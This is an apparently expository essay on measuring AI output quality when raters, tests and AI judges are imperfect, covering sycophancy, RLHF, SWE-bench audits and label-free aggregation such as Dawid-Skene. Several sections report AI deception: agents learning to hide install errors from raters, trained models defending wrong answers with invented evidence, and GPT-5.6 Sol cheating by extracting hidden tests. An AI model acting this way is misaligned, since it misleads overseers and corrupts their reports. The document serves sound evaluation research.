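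Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model were generally favourable, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it. The company released the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

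A larger A/B test would not have revealed the problem, because it would have measured the same approval more precisely. Users may have reported their reactions accurately, but what they liked in the moment was not what OpenAI wanted the model to provide. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

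OpenAI published no figures for either the approval or the harm, so we cannot estimate the gap between them. The account also does not show that expert impressions are generally more reliable than user ratings. To judge that, we would need to know how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. OpenAI has nevertheless decided that such impressions can block a release even when A/B tests look good.

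### Work that raters cannot see

When a model acts on a computer, raters may see only a log of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people rate such partial evidence. In its simplest example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips. The agent can leave any error message in the log or suppress it.

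Installing the drivers is worth 1 point and installing CUDA is worth 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. If the log shows only the driver installation, the rater cannot tell whether the agent stopped there, which is worth 1 point, or tried to install CUDA and hid the error, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If the rater considers both equally likely, they value the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

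| What happened after the drivers were in place | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error left visible | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |

If CUDA installs successfully half of the time, the two ways of attempting it have these average values:

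| Agent's behaviour | True average | Average to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors visible | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hides errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

The rater scores the worse agent one point higher, and training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors. A thousand raters with the same log and the same beliefs would also average 4.5. They wrongly assume that the agent sometimes stops after the drivers. This agent never does, so every log that shows only the drivers hides a failure. A rater who knew this would value the log at −5 and get the correct average of 3.0.

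With these values, the model benefits from hiding errors unless the rater is more than 83% sure that the shorter log conceals a failure, so moderate suspicion is not enough to prevent the problem.

Raters who are too suspicious can also distort the ratings. If CUDA installs only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point. But a rater who is 90% sure that the agent's log hides a failure would rate stopping at 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. Attempting CUDA with errors visible is worth only 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5 on average, yet it gets the better rating. The agent then learns to attempt CUDA when it should stop, because visible errors show that it isn't hiding a failure.

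Lang and colleagues confirmed these results by training agents on simulated ratings, so we cannot tell from the example how often real raters make such mistakes. In the first case, the agent learned to hide errors even when the training method used an exact model of the rater's beliefs, because the ratings did not contain enough information to identify the true values. An evaluator could solve the problem more directly by letting raters see the suppressed messages or test whether CUDA works.

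### Training a model on imperfect approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can increase the share of bad outputs that people accept. They trained small models, released in 2023 and 2024, with RLHF or a close imitation of it. People then judged answers to 250 questions on each task from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The false acceptance rates below cover only questions that the model got wrong both times:

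| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. Raters spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they had not become careless. Wrong programs had become harder to read, and some passed every test a rater wrote. On the reading task, the trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

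The programming reward shows how closely a crude proxy can match human approval. Passing the two easiest tests correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between two raters. Correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code cut each story so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, according to GPT-4o. The reward model did not see the story at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only reward arguments that sounded right. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same answer, A or B, to about 98% of questions.

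They then supplied the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%. Next, they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern seems to have depended on more than the missing text.

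The critique by Chandna and colleagues is limited because they retrained the model in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. On the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not test what difference this made. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

Together, the two studies support a narrower conclusion than the original title suggests. People in the experiment accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, so approval can rise without a gain in correctness. But the model could not find the right answer during that training, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often this happens when a model can find it.

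### Code that passes its tests but would be rejected

Automated tests can also serve as the reference judgement, but people may notice problems that the tests miss. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, who decide what enters a software project, to review patches from SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between 2024 and 2025, and 47 human patches that the same projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

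The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR used this as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' average score on the automated tests was still 24 percentage points higher than their average score from the maintainers. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

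The adjusted score of 50% is imprecise because its baseline comes from 47 human patches. The baseline's 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score could be from about 42% to 62%. METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty. Dividing by 0.68 is also correct only if maintainers never accept an unsuitable patch. If they accepted 10% of unsuitable patches, the Rogan–Gladen formula would adjust the raw 34% to (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10) = 41%.

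Part of the gap arises because the two methods measure different things. The tests check whether a patch fixes the bug, while maintainers also reject patches that are verbose or ignore the project's conventions. They rejected other patches because they broke unrelated code or did not properly fix the bug, which are failures by any definition. Calling the test score "the share of bugs fixed" is therefore partly wrong, and calling it "the share of usable patches" is much less accurate.

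The models had only one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The study also found weak evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the test scores, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release. In an earlier comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 much larger tasks, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

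Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. In METR's smaller check of patches that had failed, maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 bugs, but 27 bugs are too few to show how common the problem is.

### When a model passes by cheating

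An output can also pass in a way the evaluator never intended. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model submitted code that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

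The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the first figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. The last figure would put it far ahead. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

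Each rule estimates a different quantity. Counting every cheating attempt as a success measures how often the model passes by any means. Counting it as a failure measures how often the model completes the task within the rules, but may underrate what the model could do if cheating were impossible. Discarding the attempts creates the same problem as missing ratings, since the model may have cheated mostly on tasks it could not otherwise solve. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

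The range from 11 to 270 hours makes the underlying disagreement look larger than it is. A time horizon is very sensitive to results on long tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Changing the verdict on one of those five would move the success rate in that group by 20 percentage points, but would change the average over all tasks much less.

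The two lower figures also depend on METR having caught the cheating, since even the strictest rule counts undetected cases as successes.

### Four ways to check the raters

An evaluator can test ordinary ratings by having specialists review a random subsample. The specialists need enough time and the right tools, and should not see the original rating or the name of the model. They should review accepted outputs as well as rejected ones, because the errors that inflate the average are in outputs the original raters accepted. Since specialists are inconsistent too, the evaluator should include some work of known quality, as METR did with the human patches.

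Planting outputs with known faults gives a direct estimate of a. If raters accept 22 or 23 of 100 planted failures, a is about 0.225, and the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects an acceptance rate of 66% to the true 60%. But planted faults are often easier to spot than real ones. If raters therefore accept only 10 of the 100, the same formula gives (0.66 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) = 0.66, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that there is no bias.

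An easy check on raters can be misleading. Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that answered a different prompt, and crowd workers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. The workers were clearly paying attention, but workers recruited in the same way missed many factual errors. Workers also marked the misplaced outputs as less factual, although the prompt doesn't affect whether a statement is true. Planted faults should therefore resemble the model's own subtle mistakes, such as one wrong figure in an otherwise correct answer.

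To test whether time is the problem, the evaluator can randomly assign outputs to a short or a long rating period. If raters accept 66% of outputs in three minutes and 60% in thirty, haste raises the average by about six points. Detecting a difference of this size 80% of the time takes about 1,000 outputs in each group. If the two averages match, the ratings may be sound, or the raters may lack the knowledge to use the extra time. Casper and colleagues cite a case in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries even without a time limit, which suggests that lack of knowledge is sometimes the explanation.

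Finally, the evaluator can wait for outcomes that do not depend on anyone's first impression. A software team can record how many accepted patches it later has to reverse, and a company can ask users a month later whether the advice they received was useful. Such results come too late for most release decisions, and they exist only for outputs that people used, unless the evaluator also tries out a random sample of the rejected ones.

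### Using an audit to correct ordinary ratings

A careful audit is usually too expensive to apply to every output, just as human labels are too expensive to replace every automated score. The same solution works here, with the audit verdict as the reference judgement and the ordinary rater in place of the automated judge.

Suppose crowd workers rate 5,000 outputs at $0.40 each and accept 68%. They also rate a separate random sample of 200, which specialists then audit at $20 each:

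| | Crowd worker accepts | Crowd worker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good according to the audit | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Bad according to the audit | 18 | 62 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

In the audited sample, the crowd workers accept 66% and the specialists accept 60%. PPI subtracts this six-point difference from the crowd's average on the larger sample and gets 0.68 − 0.06 = 0.62. PPI++ gives the crowd ratings a weight of 0.75 and gets 0.60 + 0.75 × (0.68 − 0.66) = 0.615.

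| Estimate | Value | Standard error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 crowd ratings | 0.68 | 0.007 | $2,000 |
| 200 audits | 0.60 | 0.035 | $4,000 |
| Both, combined with PPI++ | 0.61 | 0.023 | $6,080 |

The total cost in the last row includes crowd ratings for the audited outputs. Without crowd ratings, reaching the same standard error would take about 435 audits and cost $8,700.

An evaluator with only $4,000 would do better to spend it all on audits than on crowd ratings. The money would buy either 200 audits, with a typical error of 0.035, or 10,000 crowd ratings, which would still have a bias of 0.06. Crowd ratings would be better only if their bias were below about 0.035, and the evaluator cannot know whether it is without some kind of audit.

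The audit has to cover the model under evaluation. In the earlier case, a new version's mistakes are harder to notice, so crowd workers accept 73% of its outputs although only 60% are good. Subtracting the old difference of 6 percentage points gives 67%, which is still 7 points too high.

### Auditors with the same blind spots

Specialist auditors can miss flaws too. Suppose 10 of the 120 outputs they called good contain a flaw that neither they nor the crowd workers can recognise. True quality in the sample is then 110/200 = 55%, but the numbers in the table don't change, and the corrected estimate still moves towards 60% as the audit grows. Close agreement between crowd workers and specialists doesn't rule out this error, because both groups would approve the same ten outputs.

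Wen, Zhong and colleagues point out that developers often rely on reading a few examples to check whether a rising score is genuine, and that if training has made wrong answers more persuasive, the developers may be persuaded too.

It is also ambiguous when auditors find fewer faults. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could catch worse behaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less open misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

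The objection is weaker when the audit uses different evidence from the original rating. A specialist who reads a program for an hour may overlook the same flaw as a student who reads it for ten minutes, but the results of running it on thousands of inputs don't depend on how the code looks. In Lang and colleagues' example, a second rater with the same log would repeat the first one's mistake, but starting CUDA would reveal the failure immediately. For a factual answer, the auditor can look up the original source without first reading the model's argument. None of these methods helps with a fault that nobody has thought to test for.

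An audit that misses some faults can still give an approximate upper limit on quality, apart from sampling error, if auditors may reject an output only by identifying a fault that someone else can confirm. Under that rule, they will rarely reject good work, so almost all their errors will be missed faults, which make the estimate too high. METR's maintainers would not have provided such a limit, because they turned down almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted.

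## Estimating quality when no labels can be trusted

An audit works only if someone can recognise a good output. For a long-range forecast or a proof too long to check, perhaps nobody can. The evaluator then has only the verdicts of judges with unknown error rates, and must replace labels with an assumption about those judges. In this section, θ is the share of outputs that are truly correct, so it equals τ, and q₁ and q₀ are a judge's sensitivity and specificity against the truth.

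### Why one judge's average is not enough

Suppose a judge accepts 72% of a model's outputs. This average depends on θ, q₁ and q₀, and many combinations produce it:

| True accuracy (θ) | Sensitivity (q₁) | Specificity (q₀) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Any value | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The judge in the last row accepts 72% of outputs at random, so its verdicts carry no information about accuracy.

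Limits on the error rates narrow the possibilities. Suppose q₁ is between 0.85 and 0.95 and q₀ is between 0.60 and 0.80. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives its lowest value when sensitivity is highest and specificity is lowest, and its highest value in the opposite case:

(0.72 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.58

(0.72 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.80.

True accuracy is therefore between 0.58 and 0.80. Scoring a million outputs would not narrow this range.

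Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, derive the range when the evaluator knows only minimum values. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity is at least b, then

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a,

apart from the obvious limits of 0 and 1. With a = 0.85 and b = 0.60, accuracy could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.85.

The judge's average can sometimes show that the assumed limits are wrong. Under the first set, the judge must accept between 20% and 95% of outputs, so an average of 0.97 would mean that at least one limit is wrong. An average of 0.72 is within that range, but the limits could still be wrong. If the true rates were q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.50, accuracy would be 0.55, which is outside the accuracy range calculated from the limits. Feng and colleagues warn that a certification test based on wrong limits may pass failing models more often than intended.

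Adding judges alone does not solve the problem. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that if the judges' errors can depend on one another arbitrarily, the verdicts of any number of judges are compatible with every accuracy from 0 to 1. All the judges could be reacting to something unrelated to correctness, such as length. Each pattern of verdicts would then be equally common among correct and incorrect outputs, and the data would look the same whatever θ was. This remains possible even if we assume that correct outputs get at least as many acceptances as incorrect ones, because equal numbers satisfy that assumption. Without stronger assumptions, a method whose 95% intervals always have the right coverage must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

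### What three independent judges reveal

The usual stronger assumption is conditional independence. It means that once we know whether an output is correct, one judge's verdict on it tells us nothing about another's. The verdicts of judges i and j then vary together only because both respond to correctness, and their covariance is

θ(1 − θ)JᵢJⱼ.

Here θ(1 − θ) is the variance of correctness, and Youden's J is the difference between a judge's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect outputs.

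Two judges are not enough. There are five unknowns (θ and two error rates per judge) but only three independent frequencies, because the shares of the four possible verdict patterns add up to 1. With three judges, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies, which determine every unknown if all three judges are better than chance.

Suppose a model is 70% accurate and three judges have these properties:

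| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The evaluator sees only the verdicts. Their covariance is 0.0756 for A and B and 0.1008 for each of the other pairs. Multiplying A's two covariances and dividing by the covariance of B and C removes the other judges:

θ(1 − θ)J_A² = 0.0756 × 0.1008/0.1008 = 0.0756.

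To separate θ from J, the evaluator also needs the average product of the three judges' deviations from their own averages. This equals θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)J_AJ_BJ_C, which is −0.0242 here. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the three covariances removes every J:

(1 − 2θ)/√[θ(1 − θ)] = −0.0242/0.0277 = −0.873.

The solution is θ = 0.70. J_A is then √(0.0756/0.21) = 0.60, and A's sensitivity and specificity follow from its raw average. The calculation recovers the true accuracy even though none of the raw averages was 0.70.

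The method works badly with weak judges. If two judges each had a J of 0.1, their covariance would be 0.0021, about the same as its standard error with 10,000 outputs.

### The Dawid–Skene model

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method for such data in 1979. It estimates the overall accuracy, each judge's error rates and the probability that each output is correct:

1. Give each output a starting probability of being correct, such as the share of judges that accepted it.
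2. Treat these probabilities as fractional labels. Their mean is the new estimate of θ, and comparing them with each judge's verdicts gives new estimates of its sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use Bayes' rule to recalculate each output's probability from its verdicts and the new estimates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Take an output that A and C accept and B rejects. Its starting probability is 0.67. With a large sample from the three judges above, the first round of step 2 gives θ = 0.667, and the two possibilities for this output have these weights:

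correct: 0.667 × 0.909 × 0.174 × 0.873 = 0.092

incorrect: 0.333 × 0.342 × 0.792 × 0.234 = 0.021.

The factors after the first are the estimated chances of A accepting, B rejecting and C accepting. The output's probability rises to 0.092/0.113 = 0.81, and later rounds raise it to 0.94. An output that A and B accept but C rejects would get the same result from a majority vote, but its probability ends at only 0.76 because C is the most accurate judge.

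The data fit equally well if we swap "correct" and "incorrect", which makes θ 0.30 and all three judges worse than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the version that agrees better with majority votes, which assumes that the majority is usually right. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two language models as annotators, too few to determine the answer from their verdicts alone. It started the algorithm from 400 human labels and built in the assumption that the annotators tend to be accurate.

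Dawid–Skene can work well when errors are independent. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which 12 annotators of widely varying accuracy labelled 1,500 items, with three to seven votes per item. Dawid–Skene recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting.

### When judges share mistakes

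Now suppose that A and B are the same model under two names and always give the same verdict. They accept 95% of correct outputs and 50% of incorrect ones, while C is unchanged. Conditional independence can explain perfect agreement only if A and B never make mistakes, so the method gives these results:

| | Truth | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the evaluated model | 0.70 | 0.815 |
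| Sensitivity and specificity of A and B | 0.95 and 0.50 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Sensitivity and specificity of C | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.75 and 0.75 |

The estimated accuracy is simply the raw average of A and B, and the best judge appears to be the worst.

Near-copies can be hard to spot. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

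Current leading models also share many errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of responses. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Under conditional independence, the correlation between two judges is the product of their correlations with the truth, so it cannot exceed either one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that its two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. This is hard to reconcile with conditional independence, although disagreement among the human raters may explain part of the difference.

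Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, tested a Bayesian version of Dawid–Skene on six data sets with human judgements. The table shows the average error in estimated win rates, in percentage points, when the method used no human labels:

| Data set | Raw judge average | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|
| HANNA (stories) | 7.9 | 12.9 |
| OpenMEVA-MANS (stories) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
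| SummEval (summaries) | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| LLMBar (instructions) | 14.2 | 14.0 |
| LLMEval² (instructions) | 17.8 | 15.7 |
| MT-Bench (instructions) | 16.2 | 19.0 |

The method helped on two data sets, hurt on two and made almost no difference on the others. For the first three data sets, the judges were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, each with three prompts, and the same model's errors under different prompts are unlikely to be independent. Without labels, an evaluator could not have known in advance which data sets would benefit.

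### Modelling or bounding the dependence

One response is to model the dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models each judge's tendency to accept an output and each pair's tendency to agree. The best rule is still a weighted vote if the pairs' tendencies are the same for correct and incorrect outputs. If they differ, the pattern of agreement also gives evidence about whether an output is correct. For instance, judges might agree closely on incorrect outputs that share a familiar flaw and disagree more about correct ones.

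Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that ignoring dependence between judges can reduce accuracy even when the evaluator knows every judge's error rates. In their example, each judge is better than chance, but sometimes most of them agree on the wrong answer. A rule that assumes independence treats this agreement as overwhelming evidence. Its error rate stays above zero however many judges are added, whereas the error rate of a rule that accounts for the dependence falls to zero.

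They report better results than older methods on three real tasks with six judges. However, with three judges, the full model has 13 unknowns and only seven independent frequencies to estimate them from, so three judges are too few to determine it. With six judges, it has 43 unknowns and 63 frequencies, but the answer still depends on whether pairwise tendencies adequately describe the dependence between judges.

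*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes CARE, which models judges' biases and correlations without labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) models the correlation between repeated verdicts from a single judge. This method needs no labels if the judge accepts the two classes at sufficiently different rates, but according to the paper, it is more vulnerable than the alternatives to a wrong choice of model form.

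Chen, Rambachan and Tamer are more cautious and calculate bounds on θ that allow any dependence between judges. Suppose three judges all accept the same 50% of outputs, and at least 90% of those outputs are correct. Then θ is at least 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. If all three reject another 15%, and at least 80% of those are incorrect, θ is at most 1 − 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.88. They recommend recording which judge gave each verdict instead of only counting acceptances, which roughly halved the distance between the bounds in their test on toxic comments with three judges. The method still needs the 90% and 80% as inputs, and these usually come from an earlier study with trusted labels.

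Bounds can also account for dependence between a judge and the model it evaluates. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates how well a diagnostic model would appear to perform if its errors overlapped with the labelling model's as much or as little as possible. For example, if both are right on 90% of yes-or-no cases, they could agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of them.

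An evaluator cannot avoid these assumptions by checking that votes are only weakly correlated. Hossain and colleagues simulated cases in which a subgroup of judges failed together. The average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the ten judges appeared equivalent to 6.0 independent judges instead of 3.4, even though their majority decisions became less reliable.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

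Other methods do not estimate accuracy at all. They score a response by how much it helps to predict independent responses to the same task. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, apply this idea to reviews of research papers. If x is the review under evaluation and y is another reviewer's review of the same paper, the score is

log P(y given x) − log P(y),

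where a language model supplies the probabilities. Suppose y criticises the sample size. If the language model gives that criticism a probability of 0.2 before reading x and 0.6 afterwards, x earns log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10. A review that does not change the probability earns zero. With exact probabilities, the average score over many papers estimates the mutual information between the two sets of reviews, or how much one reveals about the other.

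A shared writing style would also help prediction, so another model first summarises both reviews in a standard style. A second version of the score, GEM-S, gives the language model the paper's abstract from the start, so repeating the abstract adds little to a review's score.

Xu and colleagues prove that if one reviewer's responses are a noisier version of another's, the noisier reviewer can outscore the other by at most a small margin. The proof assumes an unlimited number of papers, a language model whose probabilities are nearly right, and reviews that are independent once the paper is fixed. The guarantee does not apply to two reviewers who each notice things the other misses.

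The reviews used for comparison do not have to be excellent, but they must contain original human information. If they all came from GPT-4o, the method might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score. Human reviewers can also share a blind spot. If most of them are impressed by a polished but faulty argument, a review that praises it will predict theirs well.

On about 180 student reviews, GEM-S scores had a correlation of 0.48 with an instructor's grades, slightly below the 0.54 for GPT-4o grading the reviews directly. On conference papers, several large models scored above the human reviewers. When the language model used for scoring also received the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors stated, the human reviewers scored highest, so the models' advantage may have come largely from repeating what the authors had written.

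#### Peer prediction between models

Peer prediction uses the same kind of score to give participants a reason to be honest. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), a language model called the expert estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in log probability. Every model takes both roles, and the expert scores higher when its probabilities are more accurate.

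The main theorem assumes that all the models and experts have the same beliefs about how answers are related. Under this assumption, no participant can expect to gain by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. Other stable arrangements may exist, but none gives any participant a higher reward. A second theorem instead assumes a large number of participants and experts whose beliefs are drawn independently from the same population, and its guarantee is only approximate.

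"Honest" here means that a model reports its own answer, which may be wrong. Qiu, Carroll and Allen argue that informed answers should still score better, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. This requires the expert to know how correct answers relate to common mistakes. The theorems also do not cover models that coordinate their lies.

The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 fields. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to deceive recovered most of its lost accuracy after further training on peer prediction scores, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Direct judges did worse than guessing at detecting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap exceeded 100 times. The deceptive models in these tests were following instructions to deceive and competed with honest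 ones, so the results are weaker evidence about models that all learn the same misleading habit.

Like Bradley–Terry scores, these scores are only relative, so they cannot show that a model is 70% accurate.

### Tests that can expose a bad judge

Without labels, an evaluator can still check whether a judge contradicts itself. Suppose reversing the order of two answers changes a judge's choice in 30% of pairs. If one answer in each pair is truly better, exactly one of the two contradictory choices is wrong. The judge's average error rate over both orders is therefore at least 15%.

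This is only a lower limit. A judge that always chooses the longer answer never contradicts itself, so it gets a perfect score. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* describes the same weakness in a measure of disagreement within a panel, which is zero both when all the judges are right and when all are wrong.

A stronger test is to damage an output in a way that must make it worse, then check whether its score falls. Xu and colleagues replaced human reviews with ones Claude 3 Sonnet wrote from the paper's abstract alone. A GPT-4o judge's scores rose by 0.72 standard deviations, while GEM-S scores fell by 0.57. The GPT-4o judge also gave slightly higher scores when the researchers added meaningless sentences, but lower scores when they deleted every other sentence, so a judge can pass one such test and fail another.

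Passing all these tests would show only that the judge resists the faults the evaluator thought of. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) measures how much a judge's scores move under chosen changes and limits the effect of the biases this reveals, but it makes no claim about the judge's absolute accuracy.

### Testing the assumptions against later outcomes

If some outputs eventually prove right or wrong, the evaluator can check the assumption that replaced the labels:

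| Method | Assumption in place of labels | Check once outcomes arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on error rates | The judge's true rates lie within the limits | Measure the rates on outputs with known outcomes |
| Dawid–Skene | Errors are independent given the truth, and most judges are better than chance | Among bad outputs, and separately among good ones, test whether verdicts are uncorrelated |
| Models of dependence | The dependence has the assumed form | Compare the predicted probabilities with the share that proved correct |
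| Mutual information | Other responses contain information about quality, and the language model predicts them well | Test whether higher-scoring models had better outcomes |
| Peer prediction | Beliefs are shared or widely sampled, and models do not collude | Test whether higher-scoring models had better outcomes |
| Consistency tests | The chosen changes should not affect the verdict, or should lower it | Compare the judge's verdicts with the outcomes |

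In the example with identical judges, the covariance between A and B among incorrect outputs should be zero under Dawid–Skene, but the actual covariance would be 0.25. The overall accuracy estimate of 0.815 would also fail a check against 100 randomly chosen outcomes, which would give an accuracy of about 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.05.

To score individual probabilities, the evaluator can use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. An example is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Dawid–Skene gives a probability of 1 to every output that A and B accept, but only 82% of these are correct. Its average squared difference on them would be 0.18, compared with 0.15 for a forecast of 0.82.

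To make these checks fair, the evaluator should record the estimates before the outcomes arrive and, as before, include a random sample of rejected outputs. Passing the check only on forecasts that resolve early would not justify the same assumption for long-range ones, because judges may share many more mistakes about the next decade than about next month.
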